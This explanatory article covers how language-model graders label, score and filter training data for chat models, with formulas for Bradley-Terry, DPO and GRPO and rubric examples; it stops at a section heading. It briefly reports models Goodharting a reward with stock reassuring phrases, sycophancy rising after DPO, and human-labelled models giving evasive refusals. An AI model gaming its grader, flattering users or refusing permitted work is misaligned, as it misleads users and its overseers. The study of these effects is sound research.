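# Language models as graders in the training of chat models, and how to tell whether they change style

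## What an automated grader is and where it enters training

An automated grader is a language model that scores or compares another language model's outputs during that model's training. Originally, people read two or more answers to a request and said which was better, and training pushed the model toward answers like the ones they preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) says that human data was the only viable source when developers began to train models this way, but that this quickly stopped being true as models improved. Language models now do much of this work. Training can carry a grader's preferences, in wording as well as substance, into the model it grades.

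### From raw text to a chat model

Chat models go through four kinds of training, and one example request can illustrate what each does. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, includes this typical request: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

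In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the career prompt, it might produce five ideas, or it might add a second instruction and the rest of a worksheet. In a real example from The RLHF Book, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, some news items and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the later stages, replied in two sentences and stopped.

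Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Somebody writes a good reply to the career prompt that gives five ideas and then stops, and training raises the probability of each token in that reply. After thousands of these examples, the model answers requests instead of continuing their text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and label data.

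Imitation only shows the model what to write, while preference training also shows it what to avoid. The model writes several replies to the career prompt, and a labeller judges which is better. Two replies to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, form a preference pair. Lambert notes that InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Developers commonly use such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, called the reward. This network is usually an adapted language model. The more likely a labeller is to choose the reply, the higher the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves.

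In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on replies it writes itself. It writes new replies to the career prompt, each reply receives a reward, and training shifts the model's probabilities toward the replies that received higher rewards. The model under training is called the policy, an older term for anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each reply the policy writes for scoring is called a rollout. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score the replies instead. Developers also save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, which they can use to find out roughly when a habit appeared.

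### Graders, checking programs and ranking models

Some rewards need no judgement. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a unit test (a small program that runs the function on known inputs) can check whether it works. If the task is to calculate a sum, a program can compare the final number with an answer key. The career prompt has no answer key, but a grader can still score the five ideas or choose between two lists of ideas. Developers often give the grader a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. Lambert reprints a rubric of ten criteria for a request about a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the reply includes exactly five artifacts, which the grader can check by counting. Another is that the reply uses engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which leaves much more to the grader's judgement.

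The word "grader" is used loosely. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a set of tools the company is withdrawing, applies it to string comparisons, Python scripts and prompted language models. Only the prompted model is a grader in the sense that matters for style. A string comparison that checks a reply for the right city returns 1 or 0 whatever the tone. Programs can still reward style by accident. The same documentation offers text-similarity scores, and several of these are higher for a reply that echoes the reference answer's phrasing than for an equally correct reply in other words.

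A reward model is similar to a grader, but it learns its standard from preference pairs and outputs only a number, while a grader follows instructions in ordinary language and can write out its reasons before giving a verdict. The two are often used in sequence. The grader labels the pairs and the reward model is trained on them, so the grader's biases persist in the reward model after the grader is no longer used.

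Language models also rank finished chat models. MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, prompts a model to compare two assistants' answers and name a winner or a tie, with an explicit instruction to disregard length. The verdict is reported as a result and is not used to train either assistant. The same model can grade both during training and afterward. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically written rubrics, used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to score the rollouts of a small policy during training and then to grade the trained policy on 500 prompts held back from training. The test used rubrics written by human experts, which limits the overlap between the two rounds of grading. Still, if the model overrates a style in training, it may well overrate that style in the test too, and the policy will then look better than it is.

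### Where a verdict enters

A grader's verdict can reach the policy as a label, as a reward or as a filter.

The grader's verdict can serve as a label, replacing the human labeller's choice. The grader reads two replies to the career prompt and picks the better one, and the labelled pair goes into preference training like any other. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a grader's labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

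When the grader's verdict is used as a reward, it acts on the policy directly, without preference pairs. The policy writes, say, eight replies to the career prompt, the grader scores all eight, and training favours the higher scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a system of this kind. Simple rules and test cases supply rewards where answers are easy to check. For everything else, the policy scores its own rollouts with the help of rubrics, and RL trains its grading along with its writing. The report credits this arrangement with "highly robust scoring". However, a habit of style in the writing and a preference for that habit in the grading could also develop together, with no outside model as a check.

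Filtering is the least visible way a grader enters training. A model writes many replies to the career prompt, the grader scores them, and developers keep the best as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The policy learns to imitate these replies but never receives their scores, and the replies look like any other training data. If the grader tended to give higher scores to replies with bullet points, the only trace is that bullet points are more common in the dataset than in the model's unfiltered replies.

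These routes can also be used in sequence, so that a grader affects the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek applied RL to specialist models for separate domains such as mathematics and coding. It then trained the released model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists. A grader could therefore have shaped the released model's prose even though the last stage was imitation.

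### Why developers use graders

The plainest reason to use a model as the grader is cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading model costs less than one cent. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for grading with rubrics, reports that grading a small training run of 50 steps cost about $12. Each step used 32 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, so the grader checked about 12,800 rollouts against roughly seven criteria each, at about a tenth of a cent per rollout. At one dollar per rollout, human readers would have cost about a thousand times as much. The comparison is rough, since a preference label and a rubric score are different kinds of judgment, and the run was a demonstration on a policy of four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),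 which is small by current standards.

Low prices depend partly on the choice of grader, and the model that grades every rollout is often weaker than the best one available. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a study of RL with rubrics, considered five candidate graders, including the small open model gpt-oss-20b. It used three leading models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, only for reference judgements on 40 answers.

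Speed matters as much as price in RL. The policy changes at every step, so old labels don't cover its new rollouts. Nobody could read 256 replies between steps without stopping the run. Bai and colleagues also gave shorter iteration time as one of their motives for using an automated grader, because a new objective no longer required a new round of human labelling.

Other requests are like the career prompt. The RLHF Book describes the field's core problem as the impossibility of writing human preferences down as a precise function. OpenAI's documentation recommends using a language model as the grader where code is not enough.

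The shift from people to automated graders took less than a decade. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short clips of play, and researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. InstructGPT followed in early 2022, and ChatGPT, trained in nearly the same way, at the end of that year. According to Lambert, Constitutional AI, also from 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data in this kind of training. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, made model-generated preference labels common in open research. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. Voting over six verdicts raised the model's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, from 87.0 to 89.6. Rubrics spread as a source of rewards in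 late 2024 and 2025, and by 2026 DeepSeek-V4 had dropped the conventional reward model trained on extensive human labels.

People still provide preference data, and Lambert reports that leading laboratories continue to treat it as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while model-made preference data has little noise but a strong bias. For style, this is probably the most important fact about graders. If some labellers like exclamation marks and others dislike them, their preferences partly cancel. A single grader that slightly favours them applies the same bias to all 12,800 rollouts, and the small effects add up over training.

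### Style, and the question of cause

Style means the wording, tone, length and layout of an answer, so far as these can change while the content stays the same. Take two replies to someone who wants to enjoy work again:

> Ask your manager for one project you would choose yourself, and take a week off before it starts.

> Great question! Here are two ideas:
>
> - **Pick a project.** Ask your manager for one you would choose yourself.
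> - **Rest first.** Take a week off before it starts.

Both replies give the same advice, but the second adds a compliment, bold labels and a list, and is one and a half times as long. Each of these differences is a style feature, a property that a program can count.

Style and content are seldom so easy to separate in real answers. The RLHF Book illustrates layout with two replies to a question about sleep, one a plain sentence and the other a long structured plan. But the plan also includes advice on alcohol and morning light that the sentence lacks, so a grader might choose it for the advice. The book also describes preference training as largely a matter of style. Developers therefore expect this stage to change how a model sounds, and often want it to, so a change in style does not indicate a fault.

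When a chat model picks up an unintended habit, it is hard to show that a grader caused it, especially for people outside the company that trained the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a surplus of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, though the post leaves open whether a prompted language model computed that reward. OpenAI could inspect its own training runs, but outsiders have much less evidence. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, calls that work largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Two successive versions of a chat model may differ in their pretraining text, example answers, human labels, rewards and the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and any of these differences could make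 the newer version start its replies with a compliment.

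## Turning a grader's verdicts into a training signal

A grader produces text, such as the letter of the better reply or a score out of ten. Developers need a formula that uses this text to make some replies more likely and others less likely, and the formula affects how much a slight preference counts. Suppose a grader compares the two replies about enjoying work again, the plain sentence and the version with a compliment and bold labels, and puts 55% of its probability on the decorated one. Depending on the formula, the trained model could decorate its replies slightly more often or do so habitually.

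### Fitting a reward model to graded pairs

A reward model outputs one number per reply, while a label only names the better of two. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which each competitor has a hidden strength and the stronger one wins more often. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes it in this form:

> P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

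Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 0.2 gives 0.55, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers minimise this loss over all the pairs:

> loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

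The loss falls as the chosen reply's lead grows. It also treats every label as certain. A soft label keeps the grader's own probability instead. If the grader gives reply A a probability p, the loss becomes:

> loss = −p · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This version is lowest when the lead equals log(p / (1 − p)). For the grader that put 55% on the decorated reply, this lead is 0.2, a small bonus for decoration.

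Hard labels can make that bonus much larger, because rounding a consistent lean to a win discards the information that it was slight. If a group of people leans 55 to 45 toward decoration, they will label some pairs each way, and the reward model will again settle near 0.2. A grader that has the same slight lean on every such pair, and always picks its more probable answer, will choose decoration every time. The loss then keeps falling as the bonus grows, with no natural stopping point. In practice other things limit the bonus, such as making only one pass through the data, which Lambert describes as standard. Real pairs also differ in content, which usually outweighs layout.

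Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method from December 2022, was the first full pipeline to use a grader's labels in this way. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harm. They began with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human preferences. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommended a made-up app. The researchers then prompted it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it wrote that the advice invaded the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply, it advised against the idea. The researchers produced four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each revision. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

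The principles had already influenced the wording of the training examples before any grader made a comparison. The critiques may have mattered less. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated, and that the larger models wrote revisions that were about as harmless without a critique.

Grading began in the next stage, when the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A grader read the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the replies as options (A) and (B). One principle described the less harmful reply as the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", so tone was part of the standard even though the label was supposed to record harm. The researchers rescaled the probabilities that the grader assigned to the two options so that they added up to one, and used them as soft labels. They combined 182,831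 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and used it to train the policy with RL.

Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. But when the grader wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually named a winner and pushed the final probability close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues responded by clamping these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme replies. The clamp turns a 99% label into a 60% label, which under the Bradley-Terry formula reduces the corresponding reward lead from 4.6 to 0.4.

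Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. With too much training, however, the models became too harsh on some prompts or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea at some length, then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, or pursuing a measure past the point where it tracks the goal. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and spread the labels over all 16 principles, and judged from reading samples that both changes helped.

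The request for a polite and friendly person may well have produced the reassuring phrases. But the same reward model also learned from human labels for helpfulness, and the phrases alone don't reveal which labels led to them. Human labels had already led to a stock phrase in Anthropic's earlier work, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Models trained on their choices tended to answer sensitive questions with lines such as "I can't answer that".

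A fairer comparison between graders and people needs two pipelines that differ only in the source of the labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes two such pipelines built at Google, one using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and the other using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The grader was the large version of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, and the policy was the smallest version. The grader's prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the next token being "1" or "2". They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because graders can favour whichever reply comes first. Both pipelines then fitted a reward model and trained the policy in the same way. Human evaluators who had no part in the training ranked the outputs.

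| Comparison by human evaluators | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to supervised baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to supervised baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

The small differences in results between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. The large grader's labels matched human labels on 78% of the summary pairs, about as often as human labellers matched each other. Labels from the smallest version of PaLM 2 matched human labels on only 63%.

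The policy trained on a grader's verdicts and the one trained on human labels had equal win rates, but Lee and colleagues noticed differences in their writing when they read the summaries side by side. The grader-trained policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with the question "How do I get over this?", which the original posts had not asked. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the writer's age. These observations are only suggestive, because a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. The evidence on length is stronger. Both policies wrote longer replies than the baseline, and they still beat it after the researchers corrected for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy had a meaningful gain after the same correction.

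### Training on the pairs directly

DPO needs no separate reward model, because it reads a reward off the policy's own probabilities. The derivation starts from RL with a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the copy of the policy saved after supervised fine-tuning. For any reward function, one policy strikes the best balance between reward and cost, and it satisfies this equation:

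> r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z

Here π(y) is the probability that this policy gives reply y, π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, and β is the weight of the cost. Z depends only on the prompt. Two replies in a pair share a prompt, so Z cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

> loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

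Training therefore raises the chosen reply's probability and lowers the rejected one's, both relative to the reference model. The formula depends on the gap between these two changes, scaled by β, which is commonly set to 0.1. At that value, the formula gives the chosen reply a 90% chance of winning only when the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's is about 3.5 billion times what it was under the reference model.

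A change this large can come from small changes to each token's probability, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For two replies of 300 tokens each, an increase of about 4% for every token in one and a similar decrease for every token in the other are enough. The change can also be uneven. The total shift required is about 22 in natural logarithms, and raising the probability of an opening "Great question!" from 1% to 50% supplies 3.9 of that. The loss does not distinguish tokens that carry the advice from tokens that carry the tone.

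The standard loss also uses hard labels, so a narrow win and a clear one count equally. Developers can throw out doubtful pairs before training. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small project to make a model's writing sound more like speech. A grader compared 382 pairs twice, and the researchers kept the 307 on which both passes agreed. They also required the two replies in each pair to differ in length by no more than 100 characters. In the first round, training on 89 pairs took 4.5 minutes of computing time and reduced the policy's measured repetition, the flaw the graders had cited most, from 0.114 to zero.

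A check for agreement removes verdicts that depend on the order of the replies or on chance, but not those that reflect a stable preference for a style. A grader that prefers bold labels in both orders will pass the check every time, and pairs decided by that preference may make up a larger share of the data as less consistent verdicts drop out. The limit on length is a more direct safeguard, but it covers only one style feature.

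### Where open models get their graded pairs

Most companies don't publish their preference data, but the developers of open models do, so those models provide the clearest record of who wrote the replies, who graded them and by what standard.

Much of this work follows *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which built a dataset from 63,967 prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, replied to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the replies. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant. GPT-4 saw all four replies at once, so that it would apply one standard to them, and had to give a reason for each score.

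Cui and colleagues also anticipated that if the best model in the pool always wrote in the same style, a reward model might learn to recognise that style instead of quality. They included stronger and weaker models from the same families so that similar-sounding replies would vary in quality. This is a sensible precaution against a false link between style and quality in the pool, but it can't correct the grader's own preference for a style. The grader, GPT-4, was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own writing.

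Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, was the first well-known chat model to use these scores directly in DPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) averaged the four scores for each reply, used the reply with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random instead of always using the lowest-scoring reply because this gave more variety and made the task harder. A reply averaging 4.5 could therefore be paired with one averaging 4.25 or one averaging 1.5, and the label would be the same in both cases. Training took a few hours and needed no new human labels.

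Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times as large and trained with extensive human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 graded this test too, which may have raised Zephyr's score, but Zephyr also beat other seven-billion-parameter models on tests with fixed answers.

An earlier step in the same project shows that a model can pick up a stylistic habit before it sees any graded pairs. After fine-tuning on a large set of conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model often opened with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. It had learned the habit by imitating those conversations, and Tunstall and colleagues removed it by filtering them.

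Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), followed the UltraFeedback design with GPT-4o as the grader. *Tulu 3* (2024) presents the project as a complete public recipe, with its data and code. Some of the replies in its pairs came from Tülu's own fine-tuned checkpoint and others from a pool of outside models (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). When a chosen reply comes from another model, DPO makes that model's wording more probable, so a resulting habit of style may come as much from that model as from the grader.

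Ai2 labelled pairs without a grader for its next generation of models. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the developers had two models reply to each of 200,000 prompts. They always labelled the reply from Qwen3 32B as better than the one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the UltraFeedback approach needs a varied pool of models, but few models with published reasoning were available. The idea of labelling by size came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a clear difference within a pair matters more than the quality of the better reply. Its researchers trained a model of eight billion parameters on pairs from models no larger than three billion, and it performed almost as well as one trained with a recipe that relied on a strong grader.

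For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, Ai2 combined both methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 pairs were labelled by model size, and that GPT-4.1 chose the winner and loser of another 125,000 from the replies of 23 open models. It also found that the rate at which the model sycophantically sided with its user more than doubled after DPO. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the ungraded pairs alone, so the ungraded pairs had the larger effect. Sycophancy is not a style feature, but it would be just as easy to wrongly blame the grader for a change in style.

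The researchers could run this test only because Ai2 had released both sets of pairs. Ai2 (2026) reports that the research company Goodfire used the data in a similar way, tracing part of an increase in compliance with harmful requests to individual pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer release from a Japanese project that also applies DPO after supervised fine-tuning and publishes separate sets of pairs for its two models. Other open developers are moving from pairs to scores. Ai2 announced DR Tulu 2, a small model for research on the web, in December 2026. According to Gigazine's Japanese-language report, software generates both the training questions and the grading criteria, and RL rewards the model for the quality of its answers.

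### Using the score itself as the reward

Lee and colleagues had tried a version of this in 2023. A reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, so they removed it and had the grader rate each new reply from 1 to 10. They did not simply take the number the grader wrote. They read off the probability of each possible score and calculated the average:

> s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

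They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the grader, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's in 74% of comparisons. They also preferred them to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same grader, in 60% of comparisons. For helpful dialogue, the grader and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and the trained policy still beat that checkpoint 66% of the time.

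Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each, keeps information about its uncertainty that a single whole number would lose. If the grader assigns all its probability to 7, the average is 7.0. If it assigns 90% to 7 and 10% to 8, the average is 7.1, although its written score would most likely still be 7. Liu and colleagues used this kind of average, on a scale from 0 to 9, to obtain a finer signal.

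*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same prompt. Scoring each rollout suits GRPO better than comparing rollouts in pairs, because eight rollouts need eight scores but 28 pairwise comparisons. In each of the study's 41 training runs, the open model gpt-oss-120b read the user's message, a rollout and a rubric, and returned a score. With 128 rollouts per step and 1,000 steps, a single run needs about 128,000 verdicts. The prompts came from two collections of human preference data, but the human labels were not used in training.

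GRPO first converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did compared with the rest of its group:

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then adjusts the policy to increase the following quantity, in which G is the number of rollouts in the group and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i:

> J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

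The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. A positive advantage pushes this ratio up and a negative one pushes it down. The clip limits each adjustment, so with ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful rollout by more than 20% brings no further gain. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Liu and colleagues left it out by default because it had not improved their results.

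Suppose four rollouts of the career prompt score 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. The mean is 7.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the three equal rollouts each receive an advantage of about −0.58 and the last receives +1.73. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 9 would have a mean of 3.75 and a standard deviation of 3.03, but the advantages would be exactly the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the scores.

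If the extra tenth came from a turn of phrase, the whole training signal for this prompt comes from that phrase. The advantage applies to every token in the rollout, so training also reinforces the advice that happened to accompany the phrase. Over many prompts, though, the advice will vary while the phrase recurs, so the reinforcement of the phrase accumulates. A grader that gave only whole numbers would probably have scored all four rollouts 7, making every advantage zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The finer score thus lets a preference that rounding would have removed affect training, and the division makes its effect as large as that of a bigger difference in scores.

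Dr. GRPO, from 2025, is the best-known variant that subtracts the mean but omits the division. The advantages in the first group become −0.025 and +0.075, and those in the second −1.75 and +5.25. When both groups are in the same batch, the group with the large difference in quality has 70 times the influence of the other. This should weaken the effect of small style preferences wherever the grader's scores also reflect clear differences in substance.

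Leaving out the division has less effect when clear differences are rare. Most current training uses optimisers of the Adam family, which scale each update according to the size of recent ones. If the scores within nearly every group differ by only a few hundredths, as could happen once a policy answers most prompts well, the optimiser enlarges the updates largely as the division would have, and those small differences still determine their direction.

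Olmo 3's RL stage mixed rewards from a grader with rewards from checking programs, and it used changes from both Dr. GRPO and another variant, DAPO. One of these changes discards any group whose rewards are all identical, since such a group provides no training signal, and fills the batch with other groups. This works well for a program that returns 1 or 0. Fractional scores from a grader are much less likely to tie exactly, so the group with 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 would stay in the batch.

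Another change is to the division by |yᵢ| in the formula above, which spreads each rollout's advantage equally over its tokens. At an advantage of −0.58, each token receives a push of −0.0058 in a rollout of 100 tokens, but only −0.00145 in one of 400. Poor rollouts are therefore penalized less per token when they are long, and good rollouts are rewarded more per token when they are short. A policy that often falls below its group's average could drift toward longer replies even if the grader had no preference about length. Olmo 3 instead divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token the same weight.

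## Writing the grader's instructions

A grader's instructions can be very short. According to OpenAI's documentation, the developer specifies a grading model, the messages it will read, a range of allowed scores and a few settings, such as how much reasoning to allow. Placeholders in the messages show where to insert the policy's answer and, if there is one, a reference answer. In the documentation's example, the model o4-mini gives 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 for anything else. It returns the number with a list of reasoning steps. If it returns something other than a number, the software records a 0, so a formatting error by the grader gives the policy the same score as the worst possible answer.

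The hard part is deciding which criteria to give the grader. For a factual question with a known answer, it may be enough to compare the response's meaning with that answer. A request for advice or a story leaves much more to the grader's judgment, and the grader applies preferences from its own training wherever the developer hasn't specified what to reward.

### A score, a comparison or a checklist

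The simplest instruction is to give each response a single score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, used such an instruction as a baseline. It asked the grader to rate a response from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), without explaining what makes a response excellent. This kind of instruction works for any prompt and takes one grader call per rollout. A grader may give higher scores on some prompts than on others for responses of equal quality, but this matters little in GRPO, which only compares rollouts of the same prompt.

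Comparing two responses requires no scale, so it works well for labelling preference pairs. Large groups of rollouts require many comparisons, however, and the word "better" in the grader's instructions is no more precise than "excellent".

A checklist divides the judgement into smaller questions. Suppose a user writes: "I spilled red wine on a white cotton shirt. How do I get it out? Under 50 words, please." The policy produces a plain answer and a lively one:

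> Blot the stain with a clean cloth, without rubbing. Mix one part dish soap with two parts hydrogen peroxide, leave it on for half an hour and rinse with cold water. Keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain has gone, because heat can set it.

> Oh no, not the white shirt! This is very fixable. You can blot the stain without rubbing it, then cover it with a mix of one part dish soap and two parts hydrogen peroxide. After half an hour, you can rinse it with cold water, and your shirt will be ready for the next party!

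A short rubric for this request might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Lively answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a treatment that suits white cotton | 5 | yes | yes |
| Says to blot the stain and not rub it | 3 | yes | yes |
| Warns against heat until the stain has gone | 2 | yes | no |
| Is engaging | 3 | ? | ? |
| Opens by praising the user or the question | −1 | no | no |

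An answer's score is usually the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the sum of the positive weights, here 13. Most graders should agree on every line except the fourth. A grader that takes "engaging" to mean warm and energetic will give those three points to the lively answer, which then wins by 11/13 to 10/13, or 0.85 to 0.77, even though it omits the warning about the dryer. A grader that takes the word to mean holding a busy reader's attention might give the points to the plain answer, which then wins by 1.00 to 0.62. The style the policy learns therefore depends on how the grader interprets "engaging", even when the rubric is the same.

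The form of the verdict can also change which answer wins. With a yes-or-no verdict, the first grader gives the lively answer all three points for engagement and the plain one none. If it could score each line from 0 to 10, it might give the plain answer 4 for engagement and the lively one 9. The plain answer would then win, with a reward of 0.86 against 0.82.

OpenAI recommends putting examples of great, fair and poor answers in the grader's prompt. These would make the meaning of "engaging" clearer than a definition could, but if every great example uses headings, the grader may reward headings.

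Gunjal and colleagues tested checklists on a large scale, using language models to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In one version of the reward, the grader checked each criterion separately, and a formula combined the verdicts using weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to grade 16 rollouts per prompt.

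The single rating with the rubric in view gave the best results overall. Compared with the unguided rating, it improved the policy's score by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The same model, gpt-4o-mini, graded both the training and this test, and both used rubrics, so the format of the test favoured the rubric-trained policy. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, improved less, by up to 7%, but that gain is less likely to come from the shared grader or the rubric format.

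Showing the grader the whole rubric means developers don't have to tune weights, but it leaves the weighting to the grader. The grader could give "engaging" more weight than the warning about heat, and the rating wouldn't show it. Separate verdicts on each criterion record which ones each rollout met. That record may justify a small loss in performance if someone later wants to know why a policy became chatty.

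### Reference answers, and who writes the criteria

A reference answer gives the grader something to check against. Gunjal and colleagues measured its value by training policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing them on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
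| Rating with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from having either a reference or a rubric. The weakest rubric method was only 0.3 points better than rating against a reference, though the paper describes it as significantly better. Rating with a rubric written from the reference gave a stronger result, about four points better than rating against the reference itself.

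Style is another reason to prefer that arrangement. A grader that compares an answer with a reference may reward it for matching the reference's tone and layout as well as its facts. Turning the reference into criteria removes much of this influence, though the rubric writer can put some back. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric writers to cover style among other things. Where a question called for a formal conclusion, the writer had to add an Essential criterion requiring a clear statement such as "The final answer is (B)". Training on many such rubrics would encourage a policy to adopt the phrase.

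The study also tried one general rubric for every prompt, with four equally weighted lines on correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. It performed worse than the rubrics written for individual prompts, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to requirements and typical mistakes that general criteria miss. A general line on concision or engagement applies to every prompt in the training set, while the warning about heat applies only to a handful of laundry questions. General lines therefore probably affect a policy's style far more than their weight in any one rubric suggests.

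Developers can also write criteria after the policy has answered. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a rubric writer that reads the task and two candidate answers and lists one to five decisive points. It does not see the human critiques or preference labels for the pair, so it cannot fit the criteria to the preferred answer. These criteria focus on the differences between the two answers, so if the answers differ mainly in layout, layout may become one of the decisive points.

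### Penalties, weights and program checks

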